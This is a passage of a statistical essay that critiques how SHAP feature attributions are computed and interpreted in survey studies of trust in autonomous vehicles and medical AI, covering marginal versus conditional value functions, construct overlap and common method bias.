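The extra terms cancel in the sum, so correlation only moves credit between the two attitudes. For a respondent who gives the same answer to both questions, credit moves from the attitude with the larger weight to the one with the smaller weight, and the two shares become equal as the correlation approaches 1.

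### The same split in regression

Before anyone applied SHAP to survey models, statisticians faced this problem when dividing $R^2$, the share of an outcome's variance that a regression explains, among correlated predictors. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) used the Shapley value, treating predictors as players and scoring each group of predictors by the $R^2$ of a regression on that group. According to *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007), this reinvented a measure that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980, now known as LMG.

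Suppose trust really equals $b$. A regression on benefit alone explains all the variance, and so does a regression on both attitudes. A regression on enjoyment alone explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$. Enjoyment adds 64% when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its average contribution is 32%. Benefit gets the other 68%.

This is conditional SHAP with the respondents' values summarized differently. If you multiply each respondent's conditional SHAP value for enjoyment by the prediction and average over the sample, you get $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ again.

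The dispute over unused predictors is also older than SHAP. Some statisticians, including Barry Feldman, wanted any predictor with a weight of zero to get a share of zero. Feldman designed an alternative measure with that property, which would give benefit 100% of the credit in this example. Grömping finds the requirement reasonable for prediction but not for choosing where to intervene, because different causal graphs can produce the same regression.

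As with training and expected benefit, enjoyment could affect trust through benefit or merely result from benefit. Raising enjoyment by one standard deviation would raise trust by 0.8 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Grömping regards the positive share that LMG gives enjoyment as a precaution, since we don't know which graph is right.

That is sensible as a precaution, but it is a poor estimate. The effect of enjoyment on trust is either 0.8 or 0, so the conditional SHAP value of 0.4 per unit is wrong in both cases. Yet people want these shares as a guide to action. *Decomposing the R-squared of a Regression Using the Shapley Value in SAS* (2017), a working paper on the US Census Bureau's website, lists designing "the most effective interventions" among the reasons to calculate them. If benefit causes enjoyment, a company that spent 32% of its budget on enjoyment would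 gain no extra trust from that spending.

### The case for marginal SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined with the marginal function instead.

In their first example, which is almost the same as the one above, a function returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are yes-or-no answers that always agree. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second input. Janzing and colleagues consider this a failure because an input that cannot affect a function's output should get no credit for it.

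They justify the marginal version with the do-operator. If someone sets only the inputs in $S$ to fixed values, the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is the average over the whole sample. This is why the marginal version is also called "interventional" SHAP.

The name is easy to misread. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world from the corresponding number in the computer, and their intervention changes only the number. In a survey, this amounts to overwriting the enjoyment column in the data file and running the model again. The respondent's attitude doesn't change, and neither does anything that attitude would affect. Coming to enjoy technology more might also lead a person to see more benefit in it, but marginal SHAP sets the benefit column independently of the new enjoyment rating.

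This also explains how they can use causal language without knowing anything about what causes trust. The model's inputs cause its output because the program computes the output from them, but this doesn't show what causes people's attitudes.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Overwriting one column creates respondents who don't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where filling in unknown answers at random can combine "never married" with "husband". Attitudes rarely contradict each other outright, but they can still form very unusual combinations. At a correlation of 0.8, only about 1 person in 9,000 is more than one standard deviation above average on one attitude and more than one below on the other. If we pair the benefit ratings with randomly drawn enjoyment ratings, that rises to 1 in 20.

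For the model $f = b$ this does no harm, because a straight line gives sensible values everywhere. A flexible model's predictions may be nearly arbitrary for combinations that were rare in its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the effect on artificial data where they knew the right explanation. Each normal case had 20 readings of the same hidden quantity, and in each abnormal case five of the 20 disagreed with the rest. A model identified the abnormal cases perfectly. An explanation counted as wrong unless the five disagreeing readings got the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP was wrong a quarter of the time when the readings were almost free of noise, and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The marginal calculation had itself created abnormal cases by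 mixing readings from different examples.

In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values for the two models remained similar. The zero correctly indicates that the adjusted model doesn't use the sex column, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model still treats men and women differently.

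Their test on a survey is the most informative for trust research. They trained a model to use ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much each answer improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with conditional SHAP for the original model. So if a model is good, conditional SHAP roughly measures how much information an answer carries about the outcome, including information it shares with the other answers.

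The dispute between marginal and conditional SHAP relates to the different meanings of "driver". Marginal SHAP measures what a model uses and conditional SHAP measures what helps to predict trust, but neither measures what would change it.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right about a different task. They illustrate the first task with loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's characteristics by SHAP value, and set the top ones to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is expected, because the conditional ranking can lead an applicant to change something the model does not use.

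Their second task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 genes at random, and added up their values with some noise to create an artificial drug response. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that sets many weights to zero and so tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it also credited genes that had zero weight in the lasso but were correlated with genes the lasso kept.

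In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues built the response so that genes affect it, it affects no genes, and no hidden factor influences both. The only remaining problem was to find the right genes among correlated ones. A survey of attitudes doesn't guarantee these conditions, because trusting AI may lead people to see more benefit in it, and a generally optimistic person may report more of both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conditional SHAP would find the causes of trust in a survey.

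The experiment does support a more modest use, drawing up a list of attitudes to test. If a follow-up experiment can cover ten attitudes, it makes sense not to drop one just because the model happened to use a similar one instead. The conditional ranking is better for making this list, as long as nobody treats the list as the experiment's result.

### Models that fit almost equally well

So far the model has been fixed. In practice an algorithm chooses it, and when two attitudes correlate strongly, very different models can make almost the same predictions. Suppose trust equals $b$ plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between the attitudes is now 0.95. The model $f = b$ has an average squared error of 1, the lowest possible. The model $g = 0.5b + 0.5e$ has an average squared error of 1.025, because its error also includes $0.5(b - e)$, which has a variance of $0.25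 \times (2 - 2 \times 0.95) = 0.025$.

| Model | Squared error | Marginal: benefit, enjoyment | Conditional: benefit, enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1.000 | 0.80, 0 | 0.45, 0.38 |
| $0.5b + 0.5e$ | 1.025 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.41 |

A 2.5% increase in error changes the marginal ranking from "only benefit matters" to a tie. The conditional values barely move, because they depend mostly on the data, which both models fit well. This stability is an advantage of conditional SHAP, but the method also gives the two attitudes nearly equal credit for the model that ignores enjoyment.

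A researcher with a small test set could miss that the second model is worse. With 100 people in the test set, it would score better by luck about one time in five, and with 1,000, less than one time in a hundred. A large survey can therefore show which model is better in this case, at least if the true relationship is a straight line and these are the only two candidates. But real surveys have many pairs of similar questions, and the algorithm chooses among far more models.

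How the model weights correlated predictors matters too. Chen and colleagues repeated their gene experiment with elastic net, a regression method that spreads weight over correlated predictors. Marginal SHAP then did about as well as conditional SHAP had done with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating conditional SHAP took six hours. So either the choice of model or the choice of value function can spread credit across correlated predictors, and a reader who sees only the final ranking can't tell which one produced a tie.

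*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if equally good models rank two predictors in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking reflects the model at hand, a stable one survives retraining, and a complete one contains no ties. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either contradict one of them or declare the two predictors tied. The paper's remedy is to train at least 25 models with different random seeds, average the mean absolute SHAP values and accept ties.

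The theorem's coin-flip result applies to interchangeable predictors. Benefit and enjoyment aren't interchangeable, because benefit predicts trust slightly better, so their ranking should stabilize with enough data. Averaging the 25 models removes only the error from the random seed. If all 25 rank the wrong attitude higher because of who happened to answer the survey, the average will too.

### Kumar and colleagues' objections

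In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of value function. They call that choice a catch-22 because marginal SHAP tests models on unrealistic inputs, while conditional SHAP requires a second model of how all the predictors relate to each other, and that model may be wrong.

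They also show that conditional SHAP values depend on how many predictors the researcher decides to count. Surveys are especially exposed to this, because they often ask about one attitude several times. Go back to a correlation of 0.8 and the model $f = b$, and suppose the survey has $k$ enjoyment questions that everyone answers identically. Benefit then comes first in only one out of $k + 1$ orders, so its SHAP value is

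$$\phi_b = b - \frac{k}{k+1}\,0.8e,$$

and the enjoyment questions share the rest. With one question, enjoyment gets $0.4e$. With four, it gets $0.64e$ in total. The mean absolute value for enjoyment as a whole is then 0.51, against 0.50 for benefit, although the model still ignores enjoyment. A ranking by question would hide this, because each enjoyment question gets only 0.13. Depending on whether one adds them up, the questionnaire makes enjoyment look either more important than benefit or about a quarter as important.

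Some of their objections apply even when the answers are uncorrelated. Suppose a model multiplies two independent answers, each with an average of 0, and a respondent answers 3 and 0.1. The prediction is 0.3, and SHAP credits each answer with 0.15. But raising the second answer by one unit would raise the prediction by 3, while raising the first by one unit would raise it by only 0.1. Equal credit therefore doesn't show which answer it would be better to change.

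The sign of a SHAP value also doesn't show whether raising or lowering an input would increase the prediction. In another of their examples, a model with one input predicts $2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person at $x = 1$ gets a prediction of 2, which is 2 above the average prediction, so the SHAP value is +2. Although this value is positive, raising $x$ would lower the prediction, and so would lowering $x$, because 2 is the model's maximum.

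Chen and colleagues responded to the catch-22 by arguing that having two value functions is not a flaw if each suits a different purpose. That seems right, and it means that neither has to be a mistake. But it doesn't answer the last two objections, which apply even when the predictors are independent and the two value functions agree.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* offers another reply, arguing that most of the limitations critics had found, including those in Kumar and colleagues' paper, come from existing tools and not necessarily from the theory. This is partly fair for the unrealistic inputs, which better software could avoid. But the effect of repeated questions follows from the conditional value function itself, so exact computation would reproduce it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still describe the use of Shapley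 values to explain models as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) generalizes the examples with curves. It proves that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about how a model behaves.

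For example, suppose benefit is the only predictor, and take two models, $f_1(b) = b$ and $f_2(b) = 2b - b^3$. Both have an average prediction of 0, and both predict 1 for a respondent with $b = 1$, so the SHAP value is +1 in both. If this respondent's benefit rating increases slightly, the prediction rises in the first model and falls in the second. Any rule that infers this direction from the SHAP value alone must give the same answer for both models, so it will be right for one and wrong for the other.

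The theorems extend this to models with many predictors and to methods that are complete and linear, properties that correspond to Shapley's efficiency and additivity. They also assume that the possible models are varied enough that two models can behave the same way near one respondent and very differently elsewhere. SHAP averages over other people's answers, so a model's behaviour far from a respondent can cancel out its behaviour nearby.

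These assumptions exclude some important cases, such as linear models, where a respondent's SHAP value and distance from the average answer reveal the predictor's weight, and so the direction of its effect. The proof for SHAP also concerns the marginal version, although the two versions are the same with a single predictor, as in the example above. Neural networks are easily flexible enough to meet the assumptions, and the predictions of a model made of hundreds of trees can also rise and fall repeatedly along one scale. The theorems establish that SHAP *can* fail in this way, but not how often it does with survey data, where trust probably rises fairly steadily with perceived benefit.

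*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds the opposite assumption more worrying. It proves an impossibility result for simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, a description that fits many surveys better. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many criticisms of this kind as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until its target is perfectly defined.

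That is a reasonable defence of SHAP as a first look at a model, but it is weaker when a direct method is available. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out what the model predicts if a respondent's benefit rating goes from 5 to 6, an analyst can change the rating to 6 and run the model again. This is quick, and no theorem rules it out. Like marginal SHAP, it changes the model's input rather than the respondent's actual attitude, but it makes clear which input changed and by how much.

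### What the software computes by default

Survey researchers can explain a model such as XGBoost with the TreeExplainer function in the SHAP software. Before version 0.47, the default was marginal SHAP. Since then, the default setting has been "auto", which computes marginal SHAP if the researcher supplies a background sample of respondents. Otherwise, it uses the older method, which walks down each tree and follows both branches when an answer is unknown.

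Kumar and colleagues classify the older method as conditional, but note that it gives no credit to a predictor the trees don't use. In the example with $f = b$, it would give enjoyment nothing, just as marginal SHAP does. Frye and colleagues found in their LSD test that it roughly followed the marginal results but gave extra credit to the most predictive answer, because trees tend to split on it first. They conclude that the method doesn't compute conditional SHAP.

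A researcher who passes only the model to the software therefore gets something between the two versions, with no clear interpretation when predictors correlate. Theory papers such as *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) still define SHAP through conditional expectations, so a survey paper that copies such a definition and runs the software may describe one quantity and report another. The documentation is also confusing, because it says that the marginal setting handles dependence by "the rules dictated by causal inference" but cites Janzing and colleagues, whose rules are about the inputs of a program.

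*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, calls an attribution "an underdetermined quantity" if the paper that reports it doesn't specify choices such as the value function. A paper on a trust survey would need to state at least the software version, the setting and the background sample, which would take one sentence.

### Grouping correlated attitudes

If the data can't determine how to divide credit between benefit and enjoyment, one option is to group them as a single player, so that both are known or both are unknown. With only these two predictors, the group gets credit for the entire prediction, and its mean absolute SHAP value for the model $f = b$ is 0.80 under both value functions.

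The result also holds under the other problems with correlated attitudes. At a correlation of 0.95, the group gets 0.80 for the model that uses only benefit and 0.79 for the model that weights both equally. Repeating the enjoyment question four times makes no difference, because the group is one player however many questions it contains. *Sum-of-Parts* supports grouping in theory, with a positive result for grouped attributions and a negative one for single inputs. Grouping also keeps both attitudes' names in the ranking, unlike deleting one of them.

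Adding up the bars of an ordinary ranking doesn't give the same number. The conditional values of 0.58 and 0.32 come to about 0.90, which is more than 0.80, because a respondent's credits for the two attitudes sometimes have opposite signs and partly cancel. An analyst has to add the two values for each respondent first, then average the sizes of the sums. Even this matches the grouped calculation only in simple cases. When the model contains other predictors, the members' Shapley values may not add up to what the group would get as one player.

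Grouping is only a partial remedy, though. The analyst has to decide how strong a correlation justifies a group, and in a survey of attitudes to AI nearly everything may correlate with everything else. A large group will tend to rank high because it contains many variables. The dispute about value functions also applies to groups that correlate with each other. A company that learns that the "benefit and enjoyment" group ranks first still doesn't know whether to make its product more useful or more enjoyable.

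## A survey of 1,457 young adults: predictors that overlap with trust itself

Ayoub and colleagues measured trust with one question, and benefit and risk with one overall rating each. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on both points in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked about 18 specific risks and benefits of autonomous vehicles (AVs) and combined ten questions into a trust score. They presented the study in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and it is also a chapter of Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). The extra questions make the ranking of predictors more detailed, but some of the top predictors measure almost the same thing as the trust score.

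### The survey and the trust score

The 1,457 respondents were aged 18 to 35, with an average age of 20.7, and 74% were women. Most were students at one large American university. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow age range. They argue that age often stands in for something else, such as familiarity with technology, and that studying one age group makes it easier to identify that other factor.

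The survey covered personality, cultural values, self-esteem, driving style, anxiety while driving, knowledge of AVs, and trust in technology companies, carmakers and the government. For most questions, respondents rated how strongly they agreed with a statement from 1 to 5.

The trust score combines ten such statements, eight of them favorable to AVs. Three of the favorable ones are that AVs are more dependable than human drivers, will adapt well to new environments and have goals aligned with the respondent's own. The other five are that the respondent would feel safe in an AV, would trust one, would recommend one to family and friends, thinks using one is a good idea and feels positive about AVs overall. The two unfavorable statements, that AVs would be dangerous to the respondent or to other people on the road, are scored in reverse. Kaufman and colleagues counted scores above the middle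 of the scale as high trust, which put 44.5% of people in the high-trust group.

Only one of the ten statements mentions trust. In Lee and See's terms, thinking that AVs are dependable is a belief, feeling positive about them is an attitude, and planning to recommend them is an intention. The score mixes all three, which is a problem when researchers use other beliefs about AVs to explain it.

### From 130 predictors to a ranking

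Kaufman and colleagues first removed predictors that the other predictors could almost reproduce. They used the variance inflation factor,

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variance in predictor $j$ that a regression on the other predictors explains. They set the limit at 10, which corresponds to 90% of the variance. This is a loose limit. Two predictors that correlate only with each other can both stay at any correlation up to 0.95. Ayoub and colleagues deleted age because it correlated at 0.88 with years of driving, but on that correlation alone its VIF would be only 4.4.

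A lasso regression on the trust scores then left 130 predictors. Neither step protects against overlap with trust. The VIF measures only how much predictors overlap with each other. The lasso keeps whatever predicts trust well, and a reworded trust question would do that better than almost anything else.

They then compressed the 130 predictors into ten weighted combinations, added synthetic respondents to the smaller group to balance the training data, and compared seven types of model using five-fold cross-validation. The best model, a random forest, had a balanced accuracy of 85.8%. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high-trust people and the share of low-trust people classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

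As in the 2021 study, logistic regression did almost as well, at 84.0%. Each model's accuracy varied by about 2 points from fold to fold, so the difference means little. Kaufman and colleagues chose machine learning partly because it can capture interactions and curved relationships that regression misses, but these don't seem to matter much here, since XGBoost can capture both and reached only 82.5%.

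The overall balance of risks and benefits ranked first by SHAP value, followed by the belief that AVs can reduce accidents, ease of use, the belief that AVs would make driving more fun, and concern about losing control. Twelve of the top 20 predictors were about risks or benefits. It is unclear exactly how the SHAP values were calculated. The forest's inputs were the ten combinations, so importance had to be assigned back to the original questions, and the description of this step doesn't specify a value function. Kaufman and colleagues give linear discriminant analysis as the compression method, but it normally produces one combination for two groups, not ten.

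### Asking about trust twice

Construct overlap occurs when a predictor and the outcome measure nearly the same thing. It is easy to see when their survey questions are side by side.

| SHAP rank | Predictor | Closest statement in the trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance of risks and benefits of using an AV | Using an AV would be a good idea |
| 2 | AVs can reduce crashes | AVs are more dependable than human drivers |
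| 5 | Concern about giving up control to an AV | I would feel safe while using an AV |
| 9 | Concern about equipment and system failures | Using an AV would be dangerous to me |
| 16 | Concern that AVs can't handle varied weather and terrain | AVs will adapt well to new environments |

The top predictor was measured on a scale from "all risk, no benefit" to "no risk, all benefit". Someone who chose the second would almost have to agree that using an autonomous vehicle is a good idea.

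Some invented numbers show how well a question can predict trust just by repeating it. Suppose the ten trust statements measure a single attitude and correlate at 0.6 with each other. Someone writes an eleventh statement of the same kind, but uses it as a predictor instead of adding it to the score. Its correlation with the average of the other ten is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{(1 + 9 \times 0.6)/10}} = 0.75.$$

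The eleventh statement has no effect on trust because it is just another measure of it. In the real survey, the high-trust and low-trust groups differed by 1.66 standard deviations in how they rated the balance of risks and benefits. If ratings and trust scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80. This rating, the top predictor, is therefore about as closely related to the trust score as an extra trust question would be.

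Overlap also takes credit away from real causes. Suppose a cause correlates at 0.5 with trust, entirely because it affects trust, and a spare trust question correlates at 0.8 with trust. The cause and the spare question then correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In a linear model that uses both, on a standard scale, their weights are

$$w_{\text{spare}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.4^2} = 0.71, \qquad w_{\text{cause}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.4^2} = 0.21.$$

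Marginal SHAP would give the spare question more than three times as much credit as the only real cause in the model. Without the spare question, the cause would have a weight of 0.5.

Beliefs about risks and benefits may still affect trust. It is quite plausible that people trust AVs more if they think AVs prevent crashes. Overlap with one statement out of ten also has limited influence, which may be why concern about weather and terrain ranks only 16th despite being almost the reverse of a trust statement. Benefit and risk also came first in the 2021 study, which measured trust with a single question, so the ten-statement score can't be the whole reason for their lead, though it probably makes the lead look larger than it is.

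One check would be to use "I would trust an AV" as the only outcome and see whether the ranking changes. Kaufman and colleagues avoided a single question because trust has several dimensions and people are bad at putting such a complex judgment into words. A single answer is also noisier than a combined score, but some noise is tolerable with 1,457 people.

### Answering everything in the same way

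Answers to two unrelated questions can still be correlated because the same person answers both in the same sitting and on the same scale. In their 2003 review, *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues call this common method variance, meaning variance that comes from the method of measurement rather than from the thing being measured. Its sources include a wish to appear consistent, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, mood, and people's own theories about which things go together.

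The review gives a formula for how this affects correlations. Let $t$ be the share of a measure's variance that comes from the attitude itself and $m$ the share that comes from the method. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{attitudes}}\sqrt{t_x t_y} + r_{\text{methods}}\sqrt{m_x m_y}.$$

Podsakoff and colleagues take their figures from an analysis of 70 datasets. The average attitude measure had $t = 0.298$ and $m = 0.407$, and the methods of two attitude measures correlated at 0.556. Two unrelated attitudes would then have an observed correlation of 0.556 × 0.407 = 0.23. Two perfectly correlated attitudes would have an observed correlation of only 0.52, so poor measurement can also hide a strong relationship.

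Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) average seven meta-analyses and put the share of method variance at 24%. At that level, with the same correlation between methods, the two unrelated attitudes would correlate at 0.13. They also cite scholars who consider the problem exaggerated or even an urban legend.

The fuel economy question in the AV survey suggests that something like this is happening. The high-trust group believed more strongly than the low-trust group that AVs can improve fuel economy, by 0.68 standard deviations, and SHAP ranked this belief 18th. Fuel economy has little to do with whether a car is safe to ride in, so it's more likely that people who like AVs tend to agree with anything good said about them.

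A tendency to agree with statements would also push benefits up the ranking and concerns down. Eight of the ten trust statements are favourable to AVs and two are unfavourable, so a person who agrees with everything gets a fairly high trust score. That person also agrees that AVs have many benefits, which strengthens the correlation between benefits and trust, and agrees with the concerns about AVs, which weakens the negative correlation between concerns and trust.

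Suppose this tendency accounts for 10% of the variance in every answer, and the trust score has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the example with an eleventh statement. The tendency then adds about 0.10 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.08 to each correlation with trust. The 0.6 comes from subtracting the two unfavourable statements from the eight favourable ones and dividing by ten. A benefit's correlation with trust would rise from 0.45 to 0.53, while a concern's would move from −0.45 to −0.37. SHAP would rank the benefit higher even though the two matter equally.

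The survey results fit this pattern. Responses to the nine benefit statements differ between the trust groups by an average of 0.73 standard deviations, and only one of the eight concerns, about losing control, differs by that much. But benefits may simply matter more to students. The tendency to agree also can't explain why the balance of risks and benefits ranked first, because it wasn't measured on an agreement scale.

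Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust may be a worse measure than behaviour, and say that their ten-statement score reduces this problem. Averaging the ten answers reduces random error, but not any bias they share from self-reporting. Measuring behaviour would avoid that bias, though it would measure reliance instead of trust. Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Does Trust Even Matter?*, report a disconnect between people's trust in AVs and their decisions to use them.

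### Removing predictors and training again

In an ablation study, researchers remove some of a model's inputs, retrain it and measure how much worse it does. Kaufman and colleagues did this twice, taking the loss of accuracy as an indicator of importance. Removing the risk and benefit questions, at most 19 of the 130 predictors, lowered balanced accuracy by 12.0 points to 73.8%. Removing all the other predictors instead lowered it by 1.2 points to 84.6%, a drop smaller than the variation between folds.

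But this counts only what each group adds once the model already has the other. The Shapley calculation also counts what each group adds when it is added first. With 50% as the starting point, the points above guessing divide as follows.

| Order | Risk and benefit questions | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit first | 34.6 | 1.2 |
| Others first | 12.0 | 23.8 |
| Average of the two | 23.3 | 12.5 |

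The risk and benefit questions still contribute more, but by a factor of about two instead of ten. The model can get 22.6 of its 35.8 points from either group (34.6 + 23.8 − 35.8). The ablations mainly show that the groups contain much of the same information, and that the risk and benefit questions contain a bit more of it. That would help someone who wants a shorter questionnaire.

It doesn't show which group affects trust. Without the risk and benefit questions, the strongest predictor was trust in technology companies. Perhaps people who trust these companies expect more benefit from autonomous vehicles (AVs) and so trust AVs more. Or perhaps people who already trust AVs expect more benefit from them and so think better of the companies that make them. A scandal at a technology company would reduce trust in AVs in the first case but not in the second.

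As with training and expected benefit, both cases can produce the same survey answers, and so the same ablation results. A reworded trust question would appear important in an ablation because removing it would lower accuracy a lot, even though it has no effect on trust.

### Mediators and earlier causes

Kaufman and colleagues describe the risk and benefit judgments as deeper factors than age or education. But if age affects trust by changing how people see risks, a model will usually rely more on perceived risk than on age, because perceived risk is closer to trust in the causal chain and also reflects other influences.

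Prior experience is an example. Suppose a ride raises expected benefit by 0.6 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of expected benefit raises trust by 0.5. The ride also raises trust by 0.1 directly, perhaps because the car becomes familiar. Its total effect is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. In a linear model that includes expected benefit, the ride's weight is 0.1, and marginal SHAP uses that weight. It attributes the other 0.3 to expected benefit, the mediator.

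Readers can compare the SHAP ranks with the differences between the high-trust and low-trust groups, which are not adjusted for other predictors. A positive difference means the high-trust group scored higher.

| Predictor | SHAP rank | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of risks and benefits | 1 | 1.66 |
| Concern about losing control | 5 | −0.74 |
| Trust in technology companies | 8 | 0.91 |
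| Concern about hacking | 19 | −0.31 |
| Has ridden in an AV | 20 | 0.49 |
| Preference for predictability | below 20 | −0.26 |
| Neuroticism | below 20 | −0.17 |
| Willingness to take risks | below 20 | 0.16 |

Having ridden in an AV ranks below concern about hacking, although it separates the two groups better. When Kaufman and colleagues removed the risk and benefit questions, they listed experience among the most important factors. This could be because rides change how people see risks and benefits, or because enthusiasts, who already see many benefits, are more likely to take rides.

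### Does personality matter after all?

Few of the personality and other psychological traits ranked high, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because earlier studies had suggested that such traits affect trust. They considered whether the risk and benefit questions had made the traits unnecessary to the model. If so, they reasoned, the high-trust and low-trust groups should still differ on these traits in a simple comparison, but they found only small or negligible differences.

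If neuroticism reduced trust by making people see more risk, the low-trust group would be clearly more neurotic, whatever else was in the model. It was only 0.17 standard deviations more neurotic, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.11 between neuroticism and trust, or roughly 1% of the variance. Even without the risk and benefit questions in the model, no psychological trait ranked above tenth. Earlier evidence was also mixed, with one study linking extraversion to lower trust in automation and another to higher trust.

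The comparison could miss an effect in a few ways. Some of the psychological scales were short and therefore probably noisy. If half the variance in a scale is noise, a true correlation of 0.15 appears as 0.11, but both are small. A confounder could also hide an effect. For instance, if anxious students knew more about AVs, their knowledge might offset their anxiety. And most respondents were students at the same university, so traits could matter more in a broader population. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that personality has little to do with these students' trust in AVs.

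The same argument doesn't work for experience, knowledge or trust in institutions, because their simple differences are not small: 0.49 standard deviations for having ridden in an AV, 0.69 for knowing what AVs are for and 0.91 for trust in technology companies. These may well be causes whose effects SHAP attributes partly to mediators. The argument also doesn't address construct overlap, since the simple comparison uses the same trust score.

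### Three design recommendations

Kaufman and colleagues write that addressing the main risks and benefits through design "can drastically impact a person's trust judgments". They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they say that someone will need to implement their recommendations to make sure they are valid. This is much closer to what their data support.

Kaufman and colleagues recommend that educational campaigns and in-car displays emphasize the benefits of AVs, especially fewer crashes, less traffic, greater efficiency and more fun. They also suggest showing riders how much fuel they have saved. The advice about crashes is the most plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from another study. In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, alarming and reassuring information led to different levels of initial trust, though most of the gap closed once people had watched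 the vehicle drive. The fuel display has weaker support, because if people rate fuel economy highly only because they already like AVs, showing them their savings may not increase trust. A campaign about crashes could also lead to overtrust if AVs don't reduce them, and Kaufman and colleagues warn against marketing that builds trust without a matching investment in safety.

Another recommendation is to cautiously make communication from AVs more human-like. It is based on responses to the statement that AVs make decisions like humans do, which ranked about tenth. Average agreement was only 2.42 out of 5 among trusting people, compared with 1.70 in the low-trust group, so most trusting people probably didn't believe it. The statement is also about how AVs decide, not how they communicate. In a simulated driving experiment in the same dissertation, Kaufman found that wrong explanations lowered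 people's ratings of an AV's driving ability even though the driving was identical. But that experiment compared accurate explanations with inaccurate ones, and a human-like explanation could be either.

Kaufman and colleagues' last recommendation is that designers and researchers prioritize other factors over experience with AVs, because experience ranked 20th. They note that companies such as Waymo often claim people will trust AVs once they have experience with them, and accept that this may be partly true. The rank is a poor reason for the recommendation, because it leaves out any effect that a ride has through perceived risks and benefits. The survey question about experience also covered partly automated vehicles, so some people who answered yes had never been in a car that drove itself. Several studies that asked people before and after a ride found that trust or perceived safety rose.

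Ayoub and colleagues drew the opposite advice from their SHAP values, although experience ranked low in their survey too.

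## Finnish and Colombian studies: attributions from models that predict weakly

Both studies of automated vehicles classified about 85% of respondents correctly, partly because they asked about benefits and risks, which are close to trust itself. Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki (2025), in *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, tried to predict trust in medical AI mainly from people's background, personality and general attitude to technology. These predictors overlap much less with trust, but the model predicts far less well.

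### A tenth of the variance

In May 2023, 1,100 members of a Finnish survey panel read descriptions of AI systems for health care, such as an activity monitor and a robot surgeon. They answered 21 questions about each system, and three of the answers form a score for how much they trusted the system to make valid and accurate decisions. The 33 predictors include age, gender, ten personality questions, self-rated knowledge of AI, attitude toward technology, and the use case (the system being rated).

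Kauttonen and colleagues used CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees as XGBoost does, to predict seven scores at once, including trust and intention to use the system. They trained it on 85% of the respondents, including 15% they had first used to choose its settings, and tested it on the remaining 15%. The model explained 44.1% of the variance among the training respondents but only 10.5% among the test respondents. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has learned peculiarities of the training respondents that don't carry over to other people.

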